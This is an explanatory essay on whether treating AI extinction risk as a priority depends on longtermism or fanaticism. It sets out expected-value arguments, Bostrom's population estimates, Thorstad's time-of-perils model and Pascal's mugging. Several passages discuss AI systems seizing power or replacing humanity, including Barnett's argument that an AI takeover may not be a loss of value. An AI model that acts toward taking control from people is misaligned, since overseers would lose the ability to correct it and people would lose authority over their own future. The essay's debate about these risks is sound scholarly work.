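# Does prioritizing AI extinction risk require longtermism or fanaticism?

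## What do the two arguments claim, and what do longtermism and fanaticism mean?

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how much weight that possibility deserves relative to other problems, and those who give it a lot of weight mainly use two arguments. The future-value argument is based on the vast number of people who could live in the centuries and millennia ahead if humanity survives. The present-people argument is based on what an AI catastrophe would do to people who are alive now. The two often appear together, and critics who reject the future-value argument sometimes think they have refuted the whole case for worrying about extinction.

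### The steps of each argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give a careful version of the future-value argument. Put simply, it runs:

1. If humanity avoids extinction, a vast number of people can be expected to live in the future.
2. Good lives make the world better, whoever lives them, so extinction would be bad in proportion to the number of good lives it prevented.
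3. When outcomes are uncertain, the better option is the one with the higher expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up.
4. AI might cause extinction or something equally bad, and work done now can make that slightly less likely.
5. A slight cut in the chance of losing so many lives has a higher expected value than anything the same resources could do for people today. AI risk therefore deserves priority.

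Greaves and MacAskill attach numbers to the last two steps. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce that risk by at least 1%, or one thousandth of a percentage point. On the lowest of their three figures for the future population, a hundred trillion people, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. That is 4,000 times as much as the same $100 spent on bednets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives. But they say there is no hard quantitative evidence of what AI safety work achieves.

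The present-people argument needs no forecast of the far future:

1. There is a real chance, perhaps 1% or more, that AI will kill most or all people within the lifetimes of many who are now alive.
2. Those deaths would be a disaster for the people who died, whatever one thinks about later generations.
3. Governments already pay to reduce much smaller risks of death, and they have standard tests for how much to pay.
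4. Some measures against AI risk cost less than those tests allow.
5. Society should therefore do much more to reduce the risk.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base the third and fourth steps on cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to compare a policy's costs and benefits in money. The philosopher Richard Chappell assumes less in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He asks readers to accept only that there is at least a 1% chance of humanity developing, within a decade, a technology it might not long survive. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precaution, but doesn't specify which precautions to take.

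This argument also uses expected value. A 1% chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But this calculation uses a probability far larger than a thousandth of a percentage point, and it counts people who already exist rather than a hundred trillion future people.

### Longtermism

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea, wrote in a comment on Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that strong longtermists consider protecting future generations *the* key priority, not just *a* key priority as longtermists in general do. A government that pays to bury nuclear waste safely for the sake of people ten thousand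 years from now is acting as a weak longtermist would. A strong longtermist would want the government to judge its largest decisions mainly by their effects after about 2126.

That date follows from the formal definition, in which Greaves and MacAskill count everything after some distant point, say 100 years from the decision, as "the far future". Strong longtermism, as a claim about value, has two parts, both limited to the most important decisions people face today. First, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Second, every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a parallel claim about what people ought to do. The two claims are separate because a person may think an outcome is best and still deny any duty to bring it about.

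MacAskill prefers to promote the weak version because he is more confident that it is true and thinks the two versions currently lead to the same actions most of the time. But the weak version alone is not enough to establish the conclusion of the future-value argument, since someone can believe that future generations deserve far more attention than they get and still think malaria should take priority.

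### Impersonal and person-affecting views

The second step of the future-value argument depends on a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy on how to value outcomes in which different people exist. On an impersonal view, adding good lives makes the world better, whoever lives them. The best-known version is totalism, which ranks outcomes by the total value of the lives they contain. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, usually people who already exist.

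Suppose everyone alive today lived a long and happy life but nobody had any more children. A totalist would count the loss of every later generation as an immense harm. Someone with a person-affecting view would count only how childlessness and the approaching end of humanity affected the people living through them. Both would at least agree that a catastrophe that killed everyone next year would be terrible for eight billion people.

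### Fanaticism

"Fanaticism" is a technical term in this debate. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a gamble yielding V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

Wilkinson's main example involves a donor with $2,000 who must choose between two charities. One will use the money to distribute bednets and will certainly prevent one death. The other will research a way of running blissful minds on an exotic form of matter in the remote future, with perhaps a one in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic accepts that the research can be the better choice at those odds. Wilkinson shows that the same kind of choice arises when the payoff is finite but large enough.

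In expected value, the gamble is worth ε × V and the sure thing is worth v, so the gamble is better whenever V is greater than v/ε. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than a billion lives is better than saving one life for certain. If the value of an outcome can rise without limit, some prize is always large enough to favor the gamble, which leads to fanaticism. Some economists avoid this by capping how much any outcome can count, and some philosophers by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Wilkinson argues that both approaches have worse consequences than fanaticism.

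Longtermism and fanaticism are therefore separate commitments. A longtermist may refuse all bets at absurd odds, while someone with a person-affecting view may accept them. This is because, as Wilkinson points out, person-affecting views also permit unlimited value, such as a tiny chance of an enormously long and happy life for a person already living. Acting on a 1% risk is not fanatical either. Fanaticism concerns every probability above zero, including those most people would round down to nothing. This is the source of the complaint that AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", a swindle in which the victim accepts an incredible promise because its payoff is so big.

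### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being, including people in submarines and bunkers. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would be an example, even if it killed few people. Shulman and Thornley add the term "global catastrophe" for an event that kills at least five billion people. A nuclear war that killed six billion would qualify, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilization, even thousands of years later.

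With AI, these categories don't always coincide. Greaves and MacAskill note that a superintelligent system that seized power might settle other star systems, so the future could still hold a great many beings, perhaps nearly all of them machines. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill also says that if AI takes control from humanity, he thinks the human species is more likely than not, perhaps 80% likely or more, to survive past 2100, since keeping some people alive would take almost none of the system's resources. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, replied that there are compelling arguments for the opposite view.

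The disagreement affects both arguments. If AI takes over but spares people, a defender of the present-people argument can no longer appeal to billions of deaths and must appeal to the harm of losing control instead. A future full of machines is not empty, so a defender of the future-value argument must explain why it would be worse than a human one.

### Three meanings of "priority"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent experts. As quoted in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who agrees with the statement could mean any of three things.

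One claim is that governments should spend more on reducing AI extinction risk. The test is whether a measure's benefits exceed its costs. Many programs can pass this test at once, so AI safety can merit funding even if malaria prevention is more cost-effective.

Another view is that AI development should slow down or stop. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. The main downside is a delay to whatever good AI would do, so concern for people alive today can be a reason against slowing or stopping. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favors faster progress because he expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine and greater prosperity. MacAskill warned in 2022 that people might become accelerationists,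 meaning supporters of faster AI development, if they learned how much AI could do for their own generation and thought the danger small by comparison.

In the most demanding sense, prioritizing AI risk means that a donor or job-seeker should rank it above every other cause, so the work must do more good than the best alternative use of the same money or career. One commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that it would for someone who ignores future generations. The commenter argued that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk probably does a great deal of good, but that later donations may do 10 to 100 times less per dollar, at which point bednets could do more. On this estimate, ranking extinction risk first likely requires valuing future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. That is substantial concern for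 the future, but well short of strong longtermism.

So the answer may differ for each meaning. A person could consistently oppose a pause, give to a malaria charity and want governments to spend much more on AI safety.

### How the dispute arose

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, provided much of the early support for work on AI risk. By 2022, its organizations were increasingly describing that work as longtermist. In April, the blogger Scott Alexander listed signs of this shift: a Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund's language about humanity's long-term prospects, and a forthcoming book in which MacAskill argued for longtermism.

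Alexander thought this a poor way to introduce the danger. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Given those forecasts, he wrote, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and people could care about that without having a view about the year 30,000. He also argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to a short-termist, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anyone ever faces such a choice. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse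 is worth 7,000 lives, which good global health charities could save for about $30 million. He expected that spending the same amount on existential risk could do much better than one in a million. The comparison depends mostly on that expectation, and he gave no evidence for it.

Two months earlier, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar case in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (Nanda, 2022). He argued that a chance of at least 1% that AI causes extinction within his lifetime, or at least 0.1% that biological threats do, would be enough to support most of what effective altruists recommend. He put the chance for AI at 10–20%. He described himself as skeptical of total utilitarianism and somewhat sympathetic to person-affecting views, but said these doubts changed almost nothing about what he should do. He also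 thought his case didn't require maximizing expected value, since people who reject that rule still want bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand. But he granted that a reasonable person could accept all this and still consider global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem, so his argument doesn't settle how to rank causes.

In July 2022 a third writer, a 23-year-old man in Britain using the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, complained about people who call AI safety a longtermist cause. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* combines Cotra's dates for human-level AI with the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 7.9% estimate of existential catastrophe if it arrives. It puts the writer's chance of dying within 30 years at 3.7% from AI and 5.3% from natural causes, so AI would account for 41% of his risk of an early death. A commenter, nostalgebraist,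 found an error, and correcting it lowered the figure slightly. The commenter's more serious objection was that the statistic looks dramatic only because young people seldom die of anything. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist largely conceded this. He also accepted that self-interest alone would not justify working on the problem, because one person changes the risk so little, and that AI safety is probably not *obviously* the top cause on a person-affecting view.

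MacAskill, replying to Alexander, agreed that global catastrophes matter enormously even to someone who cares only about the next 20 years. He was less sure that the agreement between the two camps would last. He thought that more money or new evidence could easily end it, and that people recruited by fear of imminent death might leave if AI progress slowed.

The charge that AI extinction risk is a longtermist concern has persisted despite these replies. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp made it in September 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They describe a simple calculation that multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, so that no present concern can compete, including human rights. They say that the numbers look rigorous but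 rest on experts' guesses about unprecedented events, and that the method favors harms that are easy to model. They argue that rights violations might also lead to collapse, by way of eroded democracy and failed coordination, yet this path gets far less attention. They accept that future people matter and say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to what they call "moral mathematics".

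This description broadly fits the future-value argument, though what Müller and Spielkamp call longtermism is the strong version. It does not fit Nanda or Alexander, whose arguments don't depend on future generations. Even at Müller and Spielkamp's own figure of 1%, the expected death toll among people alive today is 80 million. Two of Müller and Spielkamp's objections also apply to the present-people argument. It too relies on subjective probabilities. They also reject any cost-benefit analysis that leaves no room for rights and dignity, which is an objection to adding up harms at all, whether or not the people harmed are alive today.

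Longtermists have been shifting their focus away from extinction. Hutchinson observed in May 2026 that people concerned with the very long run worry much more than they did a decade ago about dangers that humanity would survive, such as a small group using AI to seize lasting power. MacAskill replied with the results of a survey he ran that February at a meeting on existential security. The 16 respondents, a sample he called tiny and probably unrepresentative, ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second.

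## What must be true for the size of the future to make AI risk a priority?

The future-value argument owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who began by asking how much humanity loses by settling space late. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10^23 people could be alive there at once, and humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If future people were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

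Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though those numbers seem to favor speed. A delay only shortens the period in which people live among the stars, while a catastrophe removes all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is 1% of one billion. He therefore thought that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, far longer than any delay people could realistically cause. He wrote that a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible should make reducing existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four". The phrase in his title originally referred to the loss from delay, but according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite it in support of longtermism typically mean the loss from extinction.

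### Bostrom's calculation

Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), offered a much more modest estimate that leaves out space travel and digital minds. He supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. At about 100 years per life, the sum is:

- 10^9 years × 10^9 people = 10^18 years of life
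- 10^18 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

If 10^16 future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) would do as much expected good as saving 100 million people (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8).

Bostrom's larger estimate, for minds running on computers, is 10^52 lives. Giving it only a 1% chance of being correct, he valued a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His own inputs multiply to 10^30. From such figures he drew the rule of thumb "maxipok": maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He didn't consider the rule absolute, since there are other moral ends.

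The simpler sum uses 10^16, the number of people who *could* live, but avoiding one catastrophe saves them all only if humanity then lasts the full billion years. Greaves and MacAskill allow for the chance that it won't. According to a *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, their lowest estimate assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each of the ten million centuries until then. That gives 10^14 expected lives, so Bostrom's reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point saves one million people instead of 100 million. They also argue that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, because humanity might spread into space or create digital minds.

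Whether these numbers make AI a priority depends on five further premises. We can test each premise by asking how much of the 10^16 would be left without it.

### Do lives count if their existence depends on us?

Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or will exist only because of choices made today. Someone with a person-affecting view rejects this. In 2003, Bostrom calculated that, on such a view, the six billion people then alive would lose an average of perhaps 40 years each to extinction, or 240 billion years of life in total. This is about one four-millionth of the 10^18 years in his later estimate. He considered it a large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

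Considering later generations adds little on a person-affecting view, even though many people will be born whatever we do. Bostrom explains that any action with large effects on the future also changes who has children with whom, and when, so different people come into existence. Almost nobody in the far future will be better or worse off because of such an action, since without it they would not have existed.

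He allows an exception if people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the resources of other star systems, perhaps for billions of years. The stakes could then be astronomical for them too, though that possibility also gives them a reason to hurry.

People who aren't utilitarians can also accept the premise. Bostrom points out that his conclusion follows for people who value relationships, character or beauty as well as happiness, provided that some significant part of what they value keeps increasing with the number of good lives. It does not follow for someone who thinks that creating a happy person is morally neutral. For that person, the 10^16 lives are no reason to prioritize AI risk, whatever we discover about AI.

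### Would the future lives be good?

Bostrom called this a weak assumption. Most people think present lives are typically worth living, and a civilization able to settle other galaxies could presumably provide at least minimally good conditions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney also assume that extinction would be very bad, at least in expectation. They cite several writers who disagree, including the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm.

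The future could contain a great deal of suffering and still be good on balance. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a future with 10^16 good lives and a 40% chance of one that is equally bad. The expected value is still enormous, equivalent to 2 × 10^15 good lives. It would be zero if the odds were even. If the bad future were more likely, preventing extinction would be enormously harmful in expectation. A larger population therefore increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm of preventing extinction.

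Bostrom's defense shows that an advanced civilization would have the resources to give everyone a good life, but not that it would choose to, especially for beings with little power. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's post, observed that people don't even agree whether a life can be bad enough to have negative value.

### Does welfare matter less because it comes later?

Economists often discount future benefits by several percent a year, partly because humanity may not survive to receive them. Another reason is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. The future-value argument works only if the rate of pure time preference is low.

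At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, the weights on all future years add up to at most about 100, however long the future lasts. A billion years with a billion people alive at a time would count as a billion lives, and cutting extinction risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save ten people instead of 100 million. At a rate of 0.1%, it would save 100. Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could survive some discounting. It may if very large populations appear soon enough to outweigh the discount, but it doesn't on his estimate for Earth.

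Pure time preference is hard to defend, however. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, even if all the deaths are equally certain and painful. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) holds that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, and many philosophers agree. This premise is probably the safest of the five.

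### Does the effect of our action last?

Barnett doubts that anyone can answer this. He doesn't find claims about the next billion years credible, because experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. Guthmann replied that some long-range questions are easier than others. For example, an observer five million years ago who knew that humans were coming could not have predicted much detail, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

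Extinction looks like one of the easier cases because it is permanent, but preventing it this century secures a long future only if humanity also survives later centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences with a simple model he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. In this model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Some action reduces the risk by a fraction *f* in the present century only.

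1. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving one century, a (1 − r)^2 chance of surviving two, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of these chances multiplied by v, which comes to v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, that is 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is 999v.
2. The action lowers this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r.
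3. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterward. Together these equal v/r.
4. The gain is therefore (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. Let v be the value of one century. Cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, for a gain of 0.1v. Cutting it by a tenth from 2% to 1.8% adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of a future worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain at most v, the equivalent of one extra century.

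This would greatly change Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with bednets. They estimated that $1 billion would lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. Suppose each century contains ten billion lives and has a 20% total risk of extinction. Surviving this century is then worth 50 billion lives, so the $1 billion saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. Their figure for bednets is equivalent to $4,000 per life. AI safety is still more cost-effective, but by a factor of two instead of 4,000. If the total risk is only 0.1% per century, the same $1 billion saves 100 million lives at $10 each, which is 400 times better than bednets.

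In this model, a fixed cut in risk is worth less when the world is more dangerous. Yet many supporters of the future-value argument think the danger is great. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, and adds that a more modest value would weaken the objection that the argument demands too much of the present generation.

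He also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilization expanding through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60v. Growth matters much more when risk is low: with a 0.2% risk per century, the square rule gives nearly 50,000v. He also considers lowering risk in every future century at once. If the risk starts at 20% per century, a 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of v, and a 90% cut is worth 45v.

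### The time of perils

The gain is large again, even when present risk is high, if the model includes a time of perils. This is the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterward. A civilization that reaches safety can expect another 999 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next. The gain is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or 16v, which is 160 times the gain without a time of perils.

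Thorstad's results for the same 10% cut show how much depends on the length of the dangerous period and on the risk that remains afterward:

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of peril | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. For humanity to have an expected future of a billion years, as in Bostrom's calculation, the risk would later have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

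Risk might fall so far because humanity's wisdom catches up with its power, as the astronomer Carl Sagan and, later, Ord hoped. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to quantify one part of it. If all countries acted as one, they would care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, this would make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important, and the increase would be smaller for larger countries. He thinks the hypothesis needs a change many times larger.

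Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, risk would first rise and then fall toward zero. Additional consumption adds less to richer people's lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most people worried about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, though each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

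Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century, out of a total existential risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an AI able to take over Earth.

AI might end the time of perils, for example by bringing civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote and leaves it aside as too complicated for one paper. This omission is significant for anyone applying his result to AI, because the strongest reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk involve AI.

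*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI risk might not last. The chance of a nuclear war builds up for as long as nuclear weapons exist, whereas humanity may go through the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. Superintelligence may also prove impossible, in which case it poses no danger. And if a benevolent AI gained a permanent advantage over its rivals, it might suppress other threats too. The reply concedes that without such an AI, some risk could persist after superintelligence arrives. Many longtermists also fear permanent control by one power, so this solution would have to avoid creating an existential catastrophe itself.

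The reply also argues that uncertainty about the level of risk makes a long future more likely than a single average rate suggests. The *Stern Review*, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the true rate should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at about 18%. Almost all of that 18% comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

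A similar calculation limits what Thorstad's result can show. If risk falls to one in ten million per century after two dangerous centuries, the 10% cut is worth about 160,000v. The reply suggests a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-run survival, though when a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author admitted that the figure was a subjective judgment. But even a 0.5% chance of a time of perils this favorable gives an expected gain of about 800v. To bring the gain below v, a skeptic would have to put the chance under about one in 160,000, and nothing in Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis supports that much confidence. His constant-risk result is sound given its assumptions, but it defeats the future-value argument only for someone who is almost certain that risk will never fall very far.

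### Would an AI takeover end most of the value?

Matthew Barnett's main objection to the future-value argument is that AI systems that wiped out humanity would presumably still be running, and might build a civilization and spread through space themselves. An asteroid that wiped out humanity, by contrast, might leave nothing behind that could ever settle other stars. Barnett calls extinction by AI a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for eight billion people, but in his view it would not mean losing the 10^23 or more future lives in Bostrom's argument. He would therefore weigh those eight billion deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

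Bostrom's definitions are compatible with this objection. He defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe if something worthwhile takes its place. But he warns that a new intelligent species that evolved after humans died out might lack the qualities we have reason to value. An AI that replaced us might lack them too.

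In some scenarios, human extinction caused by AI would be as final as extinction caused by an asteroid, because no AI systems would survive to replace humanity. Toby Tremlett replied to Barnett that people might misuse AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could sustain themselves. The power stations would then fail, and the AI systems would stop running. Tremlett thought extinction by this route unlikely.

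If AI systems did survive, they might have no conscious experiences. Bostrom calls a technologically advanced world with nobody there to enjoy it "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry rests on the mistaken assumption that biology has a special quality that computers cannot reproduce. Dylan Richardson replied that AI systems might instead have minds unlike ours, with mostly painful experiences or only brief ones that end with each task. Richardson's "random guess" was a 50% chance that their mental states would come only in such brief episodes. These doubts can matter even if they aren't strong. If an AI civilization has a 50% chance of having no value, and would otherwise be as good as a human one, a takeover destroys half the expected value of the future, or 5 × 10^15 lives on Bostrom's estimate for Earth.

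Conscious AI systems might still want things that humans would find worthless. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) considers systems that do not share human preferences. On a standard utilitarian view, their moral value depends on whether they are conscious, not on their species. One reader replied that the kind of beings who exist may matter much more than their number, and that other humans who reflect on their values are more likely than AI systems to reach conclusions the reader would endorse. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary" from an impartial moral perspective.

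Barnett and the reader are partly using different standards. Barnett asks how much welfare a future would contain, whoever experiences it, while the reader asks whether thoughtful humans would choose that future. But even if welfare counts equally whoever experiences it, an AI future might not be as good as a human one, because AI systems with no interest in welfare might fill the galaxy with factories and create few happy beings of any kind.

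A commenter named Denkenberger replied that the stakes of a takeover are limited to the eight billion people alive today only if the AI future and the human future have almost exactly the same value. With 10^16 lives in each future, a difference of one part in a million amounts to ten billion lives. This shows that a takeover probably matters enormously, but not that an AI future would be worse than a human one. Someone who thought an AI civilization equally likely to be better or worse than a human one, by similar amounts, would expect no long-run loss. So the future-value argument needs a reason to think that AI systems would do worse on average, and the main candidates are doubts about their consciousness and values.

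Barnett replied to Denkenberger that if humans will eventually lose control to AI anyway, preventing a takeover now has no lasting effect and only delays this by a very short time on an astronomical scale. This is much like Thorstad's argument, with loss of control in place of extinction. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control in the end, but argued that the stakes remain astronomical even if the chance of that is 99%, or even 99.9999999%. On Bostrom's estimate for Earth, a 1% chance of lasting human control is worth up to 10^14 lives. At 99.9999999%, the chance of lasting control is one in a billion, and the stakes are astronomical only because that chance is multiplied by a very large number.

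## Does the case depend on tiny probabilities?

Critics often dismiss arguments that rest on one-in-a-billion chances as Pascal's muggings. Greaves and MacAskill themselves consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to strong longtermism, according to a *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper on the subject. But the case for AI safety involves several probabilities, and the objection works only if the relevant one is tiny.

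### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom turned the idea into a short story two years later. Kosonen (2022) retells Bostrom's version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. A stranger says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days there in return for ten livres. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the offer is genuine, it is worth a thousand happy days in expectation, which is more than ten livres is worth to him. If he thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more days to make up for it.

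Pascal can't easily avoid paying by giving the offer a probability of zero. On the standard (Bayesian) account of learning from evidence, someone who gives a claim zero probability can never come to believe it, however strong the evidence. So the probability has to stay above zero, and anyone who maximizes expected value, with no upper limit on value, should pay.

Kosonen also describes the philosopher Dylan Balfour's version, which is about extinction. A man in a pub claims that a secret organization is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable within two years. The brewery that makes one of the pub's ales also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. The man has forgotten his wallet. Someone who maximizes expected value might have to buy him a pint of that ale, because the whole future of humanity is at stake.

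### Which probability is tiny?

Three probabilities matter here, and any of them could be tiny while the others are large:

- the extinction risk, or the chance that AI causes human extinction
- the difference-making probability, or the chance that a given person, donation or policy is what prevents it
- the chance that the future will be astronomically large if humanity survives

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but still important because of septillions of future beings. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

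A commenter who works in AI safety gave a better version of the objection, replying that the risk might be substantial and a typical person's influence on it still vanishingly small. Suppose a comet has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and a stranger offers to turn it aside by magic in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. Handing over the wallet would be foolish because the real danger doesn't make the stranger more believable, and the wallet has almost no chance of making a difference. So a high extinction risk can't show by itself that AI safety work isn't a Pascal's mugging. Its defenders need to show that a person's work has a large enough chance of making a difference.

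The extinction risk sets a limit on that probability, since nobody can lower a 1% risk by more than one percentage point. A powerful actor might get fairly close to that limit. If a government could halve a 1% risk by regulating AI companies, its chance of making the difference would be one in 200, far higher than the mugger's odds. Brennan's reply therefore works well for regulation, which Brennan mainly argues for. It applies less to whether one person should change careers or donate.

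The chance of an astronomically large future matters only for the future-value argument.

### How small is one person's share?

Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the extinction risk by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%. The average share is:

- 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million
- 0.000001 × 8 billion people = 8,000 expected lives

This calculation leaves out future generations entirely.

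Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a one-in-a-million risk is not too small to act on, because people routinely guard against risks of that size. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practice for engine failure, and passengers are glad that they do. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. Someone who did this once a day for 50 years would have about a 14% chance of being seriously hurt.

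Voting raises the same issue. In an election with more than ten million voters, one ballot usually has less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. But if the chance is one in ten million and the better party would make each of 50 million people $1,000 better off, the vote is worth $5,000 to the country in expectation. Lewis argues that anyone who dismisses all such chances as Pascalian must also dismiss this reason for voting.

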